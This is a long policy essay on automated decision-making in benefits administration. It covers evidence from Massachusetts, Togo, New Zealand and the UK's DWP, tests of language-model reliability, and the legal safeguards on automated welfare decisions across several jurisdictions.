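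The best evidence that automatic enrolment increases take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, comes from Massachusetts. The state used to place people who qualified for free health insurance in a plan if they did not choose one. After it stopped, they had to choose a plan themselves. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2025) that this one extra step reduced enrolment by 33 percent. The people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. Officials who saw only the lower enrolment might have concluded that these people did not need the insurance.

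### How much depends on which official decides

American applicants for disability insurance cannot choose their examiner, and some examiners are stricter than others. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand used these differences to study how benefits affect employment. They estimated that for about 23 percent of applicants, getting the benefit could depend on the examiner. This figure measures disagreement between examiners and cannot show which of them was right.

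Welfare offices can discriminate in ways that records of refusals don't show. Johannes Hemker and Anselm Rink emailed German welfare offices with questions about claiming benefits, and signed the emails with either German or foreign names. They report in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017) that the offices replied equally often to both groups but gave worse answers to emails signed with foreign names. A poor answer can stop someone from applying, so there is no refusal to record.

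New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development had similar worries about its own staff. Oliver (2026), in *What's going on at the MSD?*, cites a 2024 report that nearly one in four beneficiaries could be receiving the wrong level of support, partly because cases were complicated and staff had to use many computer systems. The ministry hoped automation would remove inconsistency and unconscious bias. But its *Introducing mandatory reviews to support implementation of the Budget 2024 cost-savings initiative* (2025) lists this as an assumption, and warns that a badly designed algorithm could build existing inequities into the system.

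### Finding poor people by phone in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to give cash to people who had lost income in the Covid-19 pandemic. It had no register of household incomes and could not safely send out interviewers to create one. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government found recipients in some of the country's poorest districts.

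Researchers surveyed a sample of phone subscribers to estimate how poor each one was. They then trained a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from phone records, using patterns such as the number and timing of calls. They applied the model to other subscribers, and the programme gave priority to those with the highest estimated poverty.

The researchers compared this method with the geographic options the government had considered, which would have used people's location to decide who got the money. The phone method reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent. If a geographic rule had missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would have missed between 47 and 58, which is still about half.

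The phone method produced 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors than methods that would need a full register of households. This comparison was hypothetical, because Togo had no such register. It suggests that phone records are useful in an emergency but do not justify going without a register afterwards.

The evaluation had other limits. The researchers could not observe people's true incomes, so they judged the phone model against poverty estimates based on survey answers. People without phones had no records to analyse. If people learn that certain habits make them look poor, some may change how they use their phones.

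Later studies had mixed results. In Afghanistan, Aiken and colleagues found that among households with phones, phone data could identify the very poor almost as accurately as surveys could. Their *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023) used a randomised trial in Togo to test whether phone data could also detect the effects of cash payments. Recipients reported better food security and mental health than non-recipients, but estimates based on phone data did not show a similar improvement. A model that can rank people by poverty may therefore miss a change in one person's life, which an agency needs to know about when it reviews a benefit.

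### New Zealand's suspended payments

In 2026 New Zealand wrongly suspended the Winter Energy Payment, which its software had granted automatically, for 16,270 people on state or veterans' pensions. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, the union for government workers, blamed job cuts and a rushed law "processed by real people", and warned that automation would make things worse.

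The ministry's documents describe a process that used both staff and software, so we can't conclude from these errors that an office can fail on this scale without automated decisions. Parliament passed a law under urgency in 2025 that required annual checks for about 330,000 people. The ministry asked each person to confirm the details it held about them. If they replied that nothing had changed, software would usually renew the payment, and if they reported a change, staff would deal with it. If no reply came in time, software would "suspend, and then cancel" the benefit, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025).

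The ministry had meant pensioners to keep their Winter Energy Payment even if they missed the deadline for the check, but its first mistake was to leave this exception out of the legislation. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that a staff member asked about the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began. Over the next three months the ministry told staff, clients and MPs' offices that the system was working as the law intended. Senior managers did not learn of the full problem until 13 August.

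The second mistake was underestimating how many people's circumstances had changed. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the people who replied had a change, when the ministry had expected about a third. Staff therefore had more than twice as many cases to work through as forecast for the same number of replies. People also used the online form less than expected, and an IT fault disrupted email alerts.

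Some payments stopped while people's replies were still unread. The backlog affected 2,460 people on main benefits, who were owed NZ$390 on average, and 11,990 people receiving supplementary help, who were owed NZ$140 on average. Some people were in both groups, and some had their payments restored before missing any money. The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* describes Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner who received a letter warning that his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances. He had already been to his local office.

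The ministry's summary leaves open whether software made every suspension, but the ministry planned for payments to stop automatically. Staff shortages explain why so many replies went unread, but not why people lost money as a result. The ministry could have programmed the software to keep paying anyone whose reply had arrived. The same backlog would then have delayed corrections without suspending payments.

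The ministry blames its forecast for staff being unable to keep up, while the union, the Public Service Association, blames the loss of more than 700 jobs, almost a tenth of the workforce (*MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt*, 2026). Both explanations could be true. The ministry had chosen automation because it lacked the staff to do the reviews by hand. It did not consult the public on the plan. Its quality panel wrote that consulting the people who would use the system would have been useful, but there had not been time.

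The case also supports regular reviews. If four in five people who replied had a change to report, many of the ministry's records were out of date, and some of those people may have been entitled to more. But the ministry had to check 51,000 files individually to find out whom the backlog had affected. It has since restored the payments and paid what it owed.

### Granting money and taking it away

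Gaps in an agency's records do less harm when the agency uses the records to grant a benefit than when it uses them to cancel one. Suppose the records correctly identify 90 of every 100 people who are entitled to a benefit. If the agency pays those 90 automatically and lets the others apply, 90 people avoid filling in a form and the other 10 are no worse off than before. If it uses the same records to cancel the benefit of anyone it cannot identify, 10 entitled people lose their income.

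The evidence from Massachusetts and Togo is about starting support. It shows that automatic enrolment can reach people who would not manage an extra step, and that imperfect data can be better than a cruder rule. It does not show that an agency can safely treat missing data as proof that someone's entitlement has ended. In Jharkhand, real families lost their ration cards because of that assumption.

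Errors in granting support can still be serious. A family that Togo's model missed may have gone hungry during the pandemic, and it could not recover the money later by correcting a form. Automatic payments can also be too high, and if an agency renews a benefit without asking about changes in circumstances and then demands the excess back, the recipient is left with a debt. The New Zealand replies show how common such changes can be.

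A state can automate benefit renewals and still leave refusals to staff. RNZ (2025) reported that New Zealand's ministry planned to let software renew Jobseeker Support, its unemployment benefit, but have staff make any decision not to renew. The annual checks had no such protection for people whose replies the ministry did not receive or process in time.

In May 2026 parliament passed another law under urgency, which lets the ministry approve automated systems to make "any decision" under specified provisions, with safeguards (1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026)). The Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* describes the planned decisions as simple and rules-based, made without generative AI. These decisions include stopping a benefit as well as confirming one. The ministry expected its wider automation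 package to save NZ$158 million over five years, because more reviews would lead it to reduce or cancel more people's benefits.

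## Whether more capable AI removes the need to simplify

New Zealand's ministry says it will automate benefit decisions without generative AI, the kind that writes text. A more hopeful argument is that such AI could free governments from crude categories. On this view, governments recorded people as "single" or "couple" because they could not pay officials to read millions of life stories. A language model can read a letter, a set of medical notes and a neighbour's statement for very little money, so an office could decide each case on its full facts.

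More capable AI would remove the need to simplify only if cost was the main reason for simplifying. The agency must also receive a full account of the person's circumstances, the model must read it reliably, and the payment must be able to change in response.

Agencies simplify only partly because detailed information is expensive to read. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted uniform rules because companies and rival agencies distrusted its judgement, and making that information cheaper to read would not have satisfied them. Claimants also need to know in advance what they will get. A woman deciding whether to take a job can work out her benefit if it falls by 55 pence for every extra pound she earns, but not if it depends on a model's assessment of her circumstances.

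### A full account still ends in a category

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Scott's idea of legibility. It argues that large institutions have relied on "thin" descriptions, such as test scores or hospital readmission rates, because every case had to fit the same format. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used "thick description" to mean an account that includes the context needed to understand an act. For example, a thumbs-up means approval in some countries and contempt in others, and a record of the gesture alone cannot show which. Only trained people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so institutions could not use them for millions of cases. Kommers and colleagues think language models can now do part of this work.

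Kommers and colleagues' most concrete proposal builds on a method social scientists use to turn text into data. A researcher defines something in detail, such as signs of rage in social media posts, and scores each post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Under the proposal, a model would write and apply a definition suited to each new situation, and people would check a sample. The result is still a number, although the definition behind it may fit the situation better. They concede that a system could be presented as having escaped standardisation when it has only made standardisation "harder to discern".

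The law itself requires benefits offices to put claimants in categories. Suppose a man sleeps at his former partner's flat three nights a week to look after their son. A model could describe the arrangement well in two pages, but if the law has one rate for single people and another for couples, the office must pay him one or the other. Parliament could add a rate for people in between, but officials would then have to decide who qualifies for it.

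A model could still replace some bad proxies. South Africa's grant agency treats bank deposits as income partly because it cannot question millions of people about them. A model could read an applicant's explanation that a deposit was her sister's wages, compare it with the sister's payslip and apply the legal test of income directly. The agency would still have to classify the deposit as income or not, but it would have better evidence for doing so.

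DWP, the British benefits department, already uses a model to turn claimants' words into official categories. People who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose health limits their work, describe their condition in a free text box, and the model matches the description to a list of recognised conditions. DWP considered a drop-down menu instead, but feared that people who could not find their condition would think they were not entitled.

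DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a public record from February 2025, describes two versions of software that matches medical conditions to a list. The first compared spellings, so it turned "Chronic Fatigue" into "Chronic Renal Failure", and it matched only 35 percent of conditions correctly. The second converts each phrase into 384 numbers and picks the listed condition whose numbers are closest. It uses a small language model that cannot write prose, though DWP calls it a large language model. This version matched 87 percent of 360 real entries correctly, and DWP gives a more recent monthly average of 91.4 percent.

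The new version turns "Chronic Fatigue" into "Fatigue", which DWP presents as a success. This is a closer match than kidney failure, but it drops "chronic", which might be the more important word to someone who has been exhausted for years. Staff have to check each match against the application before deciding the claim, so the missing word need not affect the result. At 91.4 percent accuracy, they would have to correct about 86 matches in every 1,000, but DWP gives no figures on how many wrong matches they catch. It estimates that the two versions together have saved 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases, or about three minutes each.

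### Whether anyone asks for the account

A model can use only the information it is given, and claimants often do not know which details matter. When a worker in Colorado quits and claims unemployment insurance, an official called an adjudicator has to find out why the worker quit, because only some reasons qualify. A claimant may mention unsafe staffing in passing, and the adjudicator has to recognise that this needs a follow-up question.

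*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that suggested follow-up topics and drafted the questions. The researchers trained the models on questions written by some of the state's most experienced adjudicators. Claimants' data had to stay inside the state's own computer system, so they used small models that could run there.

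Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims, working with the models one week and alone the next. Reviewers from the state's quality team compared the questions without knowing how they were written. All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the questions written with its help. On complicated claims, editing the draft took up the time the model had saved.

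The reviewers preferred the models' unedited questions to the ones the office had originally sent, by 54 percent to 31 in 90 comparisons. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote alone during the trial to the original ones, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators had no backlog and knew that someone would assess their work, though they may also have been more skilled than average. If the original questions were poor because staff were rushed, hiring more staff might help as much as using a model.

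Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided questions were worse than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Models might therefore make how a claim is handled depend less on which adjudicator gets it, but two people are very little evidence. Magesh and colleagues did not measure appeals or the time to a decision. They used old claims, so nobody's benefit changed.

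Some claimants write to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) without being asked. DWP scans about 25,000 letters and other documents a day that are not on its own forms. Its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a record published in November 2025, describes a model that first checks for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as a risk of suicide or domestic abuse. The model then gives each remaining document one of nine labels, such as "change of address", by estimating whether the text implies a statement such as "this letter is about a change of address". Staff review a daily list of people who may need urgent help, and letters are still handled in the ordinary way.

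Before launch, DWP tested the model on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. DWP reports no failures on this test and says staff then checked the output every day, but the record gives no accuracy figure for real post. The most important figure is how many desperate letters the model misses, and staff cannot learn that by checking only the letters it flags.

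For other tasks, DWP has either not adopted language models or dropped plans to use them. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the department considered them for flagging urgent messages from Universal Credit claimants but does not use them. A minister told the UK Parliament in April 2026 that generative AI was not helping people directly with their claims. *DWP AI*, a blog based on freedom of information requests, reports that DWP dropped a plan for a pilot assistant for jobcentre staff to summarise claimants' notes. The hopeful argument depends most on models summarising a whole file, which was not tested in the Colorado trial or in DWP's two records.

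Claimants also lose some privacy when they give fuller accounts. A woman who ticks "separated" reveals less than one who has to explain the separation in prose. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to interpret personal writing on a large scale could use that power to find dissenters.

### Whether the model reads it reliably

Recent models apply simple rules well. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested them on two requirements for British citizenship, knowledge of English and knowledge of life in the UK. The most capable models got every case right. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, got 48.8 percent right on the English requirement, so an agency that chose a model by price could get many cases wrong. The paper also reports that leading models fail on chains of exceptions, which are common in benefit law.

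Weighing evidence is harder than applying a clear rule to agreed facts, and a model may not reach the same answer twice. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) gives an example from another field. Researchers used the same prompt five times in one day to ask Claude Opus 5.5 whether a study had used at least two glucose meters and taken at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. One run answered yes and another no, because they relied on different studies in the same document. The other three could not determine the answer. One example cannot show how often this happens, but the medical notes in a disability claim may also describe several examinations that support different conclusions.

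An agency could run the model several times and take the majority answer, which would make results steadier but not necessarily correct. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), the share of Germany's social budget that Claude gave to pensions ranged from 15 to 26 percent. Grok, another model, gave social inclusion exactly 5 percent in all six runs, but that consistency is no evidence that 5 percent is the right share.

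*Street-Level AI* (2025) tested how two small models ranked homeless people by vulnerability. Correlations between rankings from separate runs ranged from near zero to moderate, and the models poorly predicted whom caseworkers had helped. Caseworkers can be wrong too, so disagreeing with them is not always a mistake. The models are far weaker than today's best, but they are about the same size as the ones Colorado had to use to protect its claimants' data.

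A model also applies patterns from its training text. DWP's matching model learned from sources such as Reddit comments and Yahoo Answers, but not from past benefit claims. That probably helps it recognise everyday names for illnesses, but it may do worse with expressions that are rare online. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models can give people different factual answers depending on how they write. Its tests included 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits. A system that reads letters might therefore be influenced by a claimant's grammar, which a tick-box form ignores.

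### Whether outsiders can see the classification

AI might also help outsiders examine the state. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) uses "scrutability" to mean how well outsiders can understand officials' decisions and tell who is responsible for them. This is roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. Caputo argues that American agencies became harder to oversee as they became more expert, and that the procedures meant to control them made this worse. Changing one limit on air pollution recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks courts and the public could use AI to search such records with little effort and find the assumptions behind a decision.

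American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". For systems like these, Caputo proposes documenting each system's purpose, tests and versions in a file, and holding a new public procedure whenever an update amounts to changing a rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

In Arkansas, a file like this might have exposed the missing diabetes rule before anyone lost hours of care. But an audit measures performance across many cases. If a system is right 98 percent of the time, a court that defers to the audit may not help a claimant in the other 2 percent.

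Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, are more pessimistic. They call the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism", by analogy with Scott's high modernism. Machine learning discards less information than a paper form and can sort people into much narrower groups. But people cannot dispute their classification, or join others in the same group to change the rule, if the group has no name and they do not know they are in it. A woman who knows that an office has classed her as "married" can do either.

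Farrell and Fourcade's main example is credit. Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged people by sex, race or marital status, and anyone could see on a map which Black neighbourhoods they avoided. After the law forbade this, lenders turned to individual scores. Later scoring models used signals as weak as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities continued but became harder to see, and that borrowers found it harder to act together.

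Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, replies that the concept seems to apply to advanced, quasi-liberal economies, so it may not carry over to Telangana or Togo. The evidence from benefits systems is mixed, and disclosure seems to matter at least as much as the technology. Rotterdam's residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, as the theory predicts. But the Arkansas flowchart was not trained on data, and the programme's director still could not explain it. The French model was trained on data, yet campaigners have been able to quote its exact weights in court.

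A language model can also make a decision look more transparent than it is. In the glucose meter example, each run's answer included a reason and quotations from the document. A claimant who received only one answer could not know that another run had produced the opposite answer.

### What an AI tax planner has to assume

Some researchers want AI to choose the rules as well as apply them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated economy in which four or ten software agents gathered materials, traded and built houses. The agents learned by trial and error how to do well for themselves after tax, while an AI planner learned which tax rates to set. With four agents, the planner's rates improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 12 percent over rates from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Zheng and colleagues warn against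 applying the results to any real economy.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, had a language model play 100 workers, each with a written biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". These workers seem more lifelike, but the simulation still reduces each of them to a few quantities. Income is skill multiplied by hours worked. In the simpler version, a worker's wellbeing is

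u = (y^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1−η) − ψh^δ

where y is income after tax and h is hours of work. The first part makes an extra dollar worth less to a richer person, and the second subtracts the burden of working. The values of η, ψ and δ are the same for everyone, so an hour's work is no harder for a man with a bad back. Skills never change either, so no worker becomes less able to earn through illness.

The planner divides each worker's wellbeing by their pre-tax income and adds up the results, so the same gain in wellbeing counts five times as much for someone earning $20,000 as for someone earning $100,000. The researchers made that moral choice before the planner started. Taken literally, the formula also fails for anyone who earns nothing, because it divides by zero.

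In the version that also counted workers' satisfaction with their taxes, the AI's tax schedule scored 93 percent higher than current US federal rates. A systematic search around that schedule found one that scored 114 percent higher. In another simulation, *TaxAgent* (2025), a language-model planner beat the Saez formula.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the AI Economist's ranking of policies depends on the chosen measure of welfare. If the measure is total output multiplied by an equality score, a policy with output of 100 and equality of 0.6 scores 60, while one with output of 80 and equality of 0.8 scores 64 and ranks higher. A government that cared only about output would choose the first. The ranking also assumes that people take only the actions included in the simulation. A simulation in which houses never changed would have missed how French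 peasants responded to the window tax.

*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) imagines a government that lets AI continually adjust real taxes to reduce inequality. Officials would first have to define the goal, choose which taxes and exemptions the system could change, and decide what data it could use. The system would give no weight to anything outside the goal and the limits officials had set, and it would learn by experimenting on the people it taxed. It would also need every financial transaction to be digital and linked to a central national system, which not even Sweden has achieved. Such a system would make people more legible to the state than they are now.

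One advantage, according to Mökander and Schroeder, is that officials would have to state their goal precisely. The public could then debate it, which Australians could not do with Robodebt's averaging. But even a precise, published rule can have effects that ministers may not have considered, as Universal Credit's assessment periods did when wages arrived early.

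## What the law requires of automated decisions

Suppose again that a woman's partner left in March, the benefits office still records them as a couple, and in April its software stops her payment as a lone parent. Her legal options depend on where she lives. Some laws would let her put her case before the money stops, and others only afterwards. Some give her no direct rights but require the agency to test its software before using it.

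| Law | When it applies | What the person gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | A computer alone issues the decision | An official decides if the law leaves discretion | Welfare and tax follow other codes |
| EU data protection, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has a serious effect | A right not to be subject to it | National law can authorise it |
| UK rules of 2025 | No person is meaningfully involved | Information, a chance to object, human review | Protection comes after the decision |
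| EU AI Act | An agency uses a high-risk AI system | An explanation, and staff able to override | Excludes fixed rules, starts late |
| Canada's directive | A federal system makes or supports a decision | Safeguards that increase with impact | Departments rate their own systems |
| US due process | The state is about to stop a benefit | A hearing first, in some programmes | The person has to ask in time |
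| Dutch proportionality and hardship rules | The effects are too harsh | A smaller debt, or none | Somebody has to notice the hardship |
| Australian royal commission's proposals | Government automates a decision | Review, explanation, published rules | Parliament has not enacted them |

### Reserving discretion for officials

According to the text in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion if it "may" waive a repayment, for example. A margin of judgement is rarer and exists where courts largely accept the authority's own assessment, as they do with exam marks.

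A vague word in a statute therefore does not by itself rule out an automated decision. German courts normally decide for themselves what such a word means and whether the facts fit it. It can be very hard to establish whether two people live as a couple, but if the law attaches a fixed result to the answer, the official has no discretion over that result.

*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) describes the hope that automation will free civil servants for atypical cases and for tasks that need judgement and empathy. Section 24 of the same act helps bring atypical cases to light by requiring an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and that the automatic procedure would not have found. In the woman's case, the lease for her former partner's new flat would be such a fact.

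Welfare and tax have their own procedural codes in Germany, so section 35a does not govern them. The social code permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it repeats the duty to consider the information the person supplies. The tax code goes further by requiring that, if software may decide a tax return alone, the form include a space where taxpayers can write anything they think an official should look at. Using that space counts as a reason to involve an official.

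This is an easy way to include local knowledge in an automated process before the decision. But it depends on people knowing that their case is unusual, and it does not help someone who has filed no form and loses her payment because of a data match.

All these rules restrict full automation, so an authority can avoid them by having a person approve each result. On a literal reading, they would not have applied to Dutch student grants in the early 1980s, when officials pressed a button to accept the computer's answer.

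### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The article covers fixed rules as well as trained models.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Benefits agencies mostly need the last exception. For contracts and consent, the article guarantees the right to have a person intervene, to give one's view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it only requires that law to contain "suitable measures". A person refused a loan by a computer may therefore have clearer rights than one refused a benefit.

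In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even if a human nominally makes the final decision. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it withheld the details as a trade secret and said that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it.

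Under the SCHUFA ruling, a welfare agency can no longer rely on simply having an employee between the score and the outcome. A court would have to ask how much the employee's decision depended on the score. The ethics working group at Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, warned about this kind of dependence. But the SCHUFA case concerned a private loan, and the court set no figure for how often staff must depart from a score. An agency can also argue, as Cnaf did, that choosing someone for inspection does not significantly affect them.

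A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a contract by a phone company after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. For example, if the office told the woman whose partner left that it would have paid her had the record said "single", she would know which entry to challenge.

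### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, generally allow significant automated decisions. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

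The change to benefits decisions is smaller than it looks, because a 1998 statute already let a computer make social security decisions on the minister's behalf. The act's definition of a solely automated decision, as one with no "meaningful human involvement", is probably more important. A signature alone should not count as meaningful involvement. But the act lets a minister specify by regulation what does count, and a lenient definition would take many decisions outside the safeguards.

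Whether the new safeguards would cover a case like HMRC's child benefit suspensions today depends on the definition of meaningful involvement. They would apply only if the staff who suspended the payments were not meaningfully involved in the decisions. Parents could then demand that an official look at their evidence, but the payments would already have stopped.

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that a formal human presence is enough for accountability. They add that a regulator can require a system to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it is. Both points apply to the British test, since an outsider checking whether it was met would need records of how long staff spent on each case, what they could see and how often they disagreed with the system.

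### Duties that begin before the decision

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An agency that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

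Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were originally due on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and others on the same list, citing delayed technical standards and unfinished national supervision. A system already in use by that date becomes subject to the act only if its design changes significantly, but suppliers and public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

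An agency that starts using a model in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore have two years and nine months before the duties apply. The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right will probably do little for claimants before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them do not apply until then.

The amendment also made two changes that could help. Agencies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the supervisory authority. However, the amendment replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support them in learning about it.

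The act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote. Australia's averaging, the British assessment periods and the original Arkansas flowchart would probably fall outside it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, some uses of logistic regression may fall outside it too, which could matter for Cnaf's model. An agency might also argue that a fraud score only selects people for checks and does not assess their eligibility. The act therefore gives the least protection against the kind of software behind some of the largest documented failures.

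Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this problem. It covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, whether or not they learn from data. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, publish the results and place the system in one of four levels, which range from small, easily reversed effects to severe, permanent ones. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Requirements for explanation and outside review also increase with the level.

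Grading saves effort, because a change of address does not need as much scrutiny as a disability claim. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own system. The directive is also an internal government policy, so someone harmed by a breach of it may have to base a court case on some other law.

The level also describes the system's expected effects, and in an unusual case the effects differ. A month's delay in a payment is brief and reversible for most people, but a woman who loses her flat because of the delay won't get it back when the payment arrives. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that frameworks based on grades of risk rest on a misreading of welfare. Canada's higher levels also require only that a person makes the decision, not that the person has the time and information to disagree with the system.

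### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), decided before most welfare offices had much software, the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments violated the constitutional right to due process. The city let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but held a full hearing only afterwards. The court reasoned that an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting, and that this desperation would also make it harder to fight the decision.

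The city therefore had to give notice with reasons and hold a hearing before stopping payments. Recipients could speak in person, present evidence and question adverse witnesses before an impartial official, who had to decide on the evidence and the law. The court said that many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and that written statements are a poor way to judge whether someone is telling the truth. The woman with the lease could bring it to the hearing, explain when her partner had left and answer the official's doubts while she was still being paid.

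Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court refused to extend this to disability insurance. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, how much further procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It thought disability decisions rested mainly on medical reports and recipients were less likely to be destitute than welfare recipients. Under this test, evidence of frequent errors strengthens the case for a hearing. Decisions based on a match as unreliable as HMRC's, which led it to question thousands of eligible families, would be good candidates for one.

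Under current federal rules for Medicaid, the health programme that pays for home care, a state must usually give at least ten days' notice before cutting a service. If the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the state must generally continue the service until the decision, but it may try to recover the cost if the person loses. People can therefore go without this protection because they opened the letter late or feared a debt.

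A hearing also achieves little if the official has to apply the same formula. An Arkansas hearing officer might correct a wrong answer about whether a man can eat alone, but if every answer is right, the formula still sets his hours of care. Medicaid rules let a state refuse a hearing when the only issue is a law that requires an automatic change. The *Ledgerwood* case succeeded on different grounds, the lack of public notice about the new method.

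In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho went further in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, holding that a formula used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was unreliable enough to violate due process. Few individual claimants could assemble the statistical evidence to make such an argument.

### Proportion and hardship in the Netherlands

Some Dutch parents' debts were correct under the courts' reading of the law, so a fair hearing would not have changed the outcome for them. They needed a rule that allowed a different one. Dutch administrative law already forbade decisions whose harm was out of proportion to their purpose, but the courts had held that the childcare statute left no room to apply that rule.

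After the Council of State reversed this in 2019, parliament amended the law on allowances in 2020 to add a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when it has seriously unfair consequences. In 2022 the Council changed how judges test proportionality more generally, in a case about a mayor who had closed a home because of drugs. Where the case calls for it, judges now ask whether a measure is suitable, whether a milder one would do, and whether the burden on the person affected is reasonable.

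A computer can reduce every parent's allowance in proportion to the costs they have paid. But it cannot apply a hardship clause unless somebody tells it that the childcare provider disappeared with the parent's contribution, or that repayment would cost the family its home. Parents who do not know about the clause may never mention these facts. Officials may also apply the clause unevenly, which is a long-standing objection to discretion.

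The judges' power is also limited, because the Dutch constitution forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional. In 2023 the Council of State confirmed that judges may only depart from a result that parliament has fixed if there are special circumstances that parliament did not take into account. Judges must therefore uphold a harsh result that parliament foresaw and accepted. Within that limit, the Dutch rules give the reviewer legal grounds for changing a result that follows correctly from the record, which a right to human review alone cannot provide.

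Hardship clauses also affect what an agency may automate. They create discretion, so under a rule like section 35a, a computer alone could not refuse to apply one.

### What Australia accepted and what it has done

The Robodebt royal commission proposed that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, covering review, explanation and published rules. It also proposed that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easy the systems are to use. The Ombudsman later found both proposals unmet in aged care.

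The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepted both proposals, promising to "consider opportunities for legislative reform" and to consider such a body. The commission had asked only for consideration, so the government could accept the proposals in full without committing to a law.

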